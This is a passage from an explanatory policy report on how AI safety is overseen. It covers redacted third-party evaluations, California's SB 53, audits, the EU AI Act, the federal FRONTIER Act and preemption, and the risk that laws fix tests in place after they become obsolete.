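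Redactions can also leave the public with conclusions it cannot check. METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, in work that McCandlish describes as separate from the new programme. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered.

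### What the law requires

By early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord. The accord may have had some influence on them, though Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before the accord.

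California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The act also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, though employees in other roles, such as sales, may not be protected if they report the same danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel for the employees the act protects.

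The act makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company change them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. In the two-firm race, one such fine would at most cancel the gain from skipping the check, even if regulators were certain to catch the firm.

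Audits, which Illinois's SB 315 and a separate California law on auditors both address, could help regulators catch more of them. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the check it promised, but much less easily whether the check lowered the risk. A company could also pass every audit if its framework requires little of it. Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure yet whether these state laws prevent them.

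The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they test them. Kierans and colleagues note that regulators can demand this documentation, but the public cannot.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a national law for developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors released a summary under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but what they will do about AI is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

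### When the law requires the wrong measure

A rule for every company can also keep a poor practice in use after a better one is found. Suppose the law requires the check in the release example, and researchers then invent a test that costs the same but lowers the chance of an accident to 0.5%. A company that can afford only one has to run the old check, so its expected accident loss stays at $2 million per release instead of falling to $1 million.

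A required measure can increase the danger, as NASA's leak test probably did for the shuttle's seals. AI companies are still learning which of their tests work, so lawmakers who specify tests in detail are likely to choose some that soon become obsolete.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish their methods, report incidents and protect employees who object, as California does, without naming a particular test. Companies can then adopt better tests as they appear, but they can also adopt weak ones, so supporters of stricter rules also want independent audits or minimum standards.

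The same objection applies to a federal law that prevents states from trying anything else. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, criticised a proposal to override state AI rules for three years because states could not respond to new risks during that time. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies.

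Laws that are easy to revise can lose useful requirements along with obsolete ones. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
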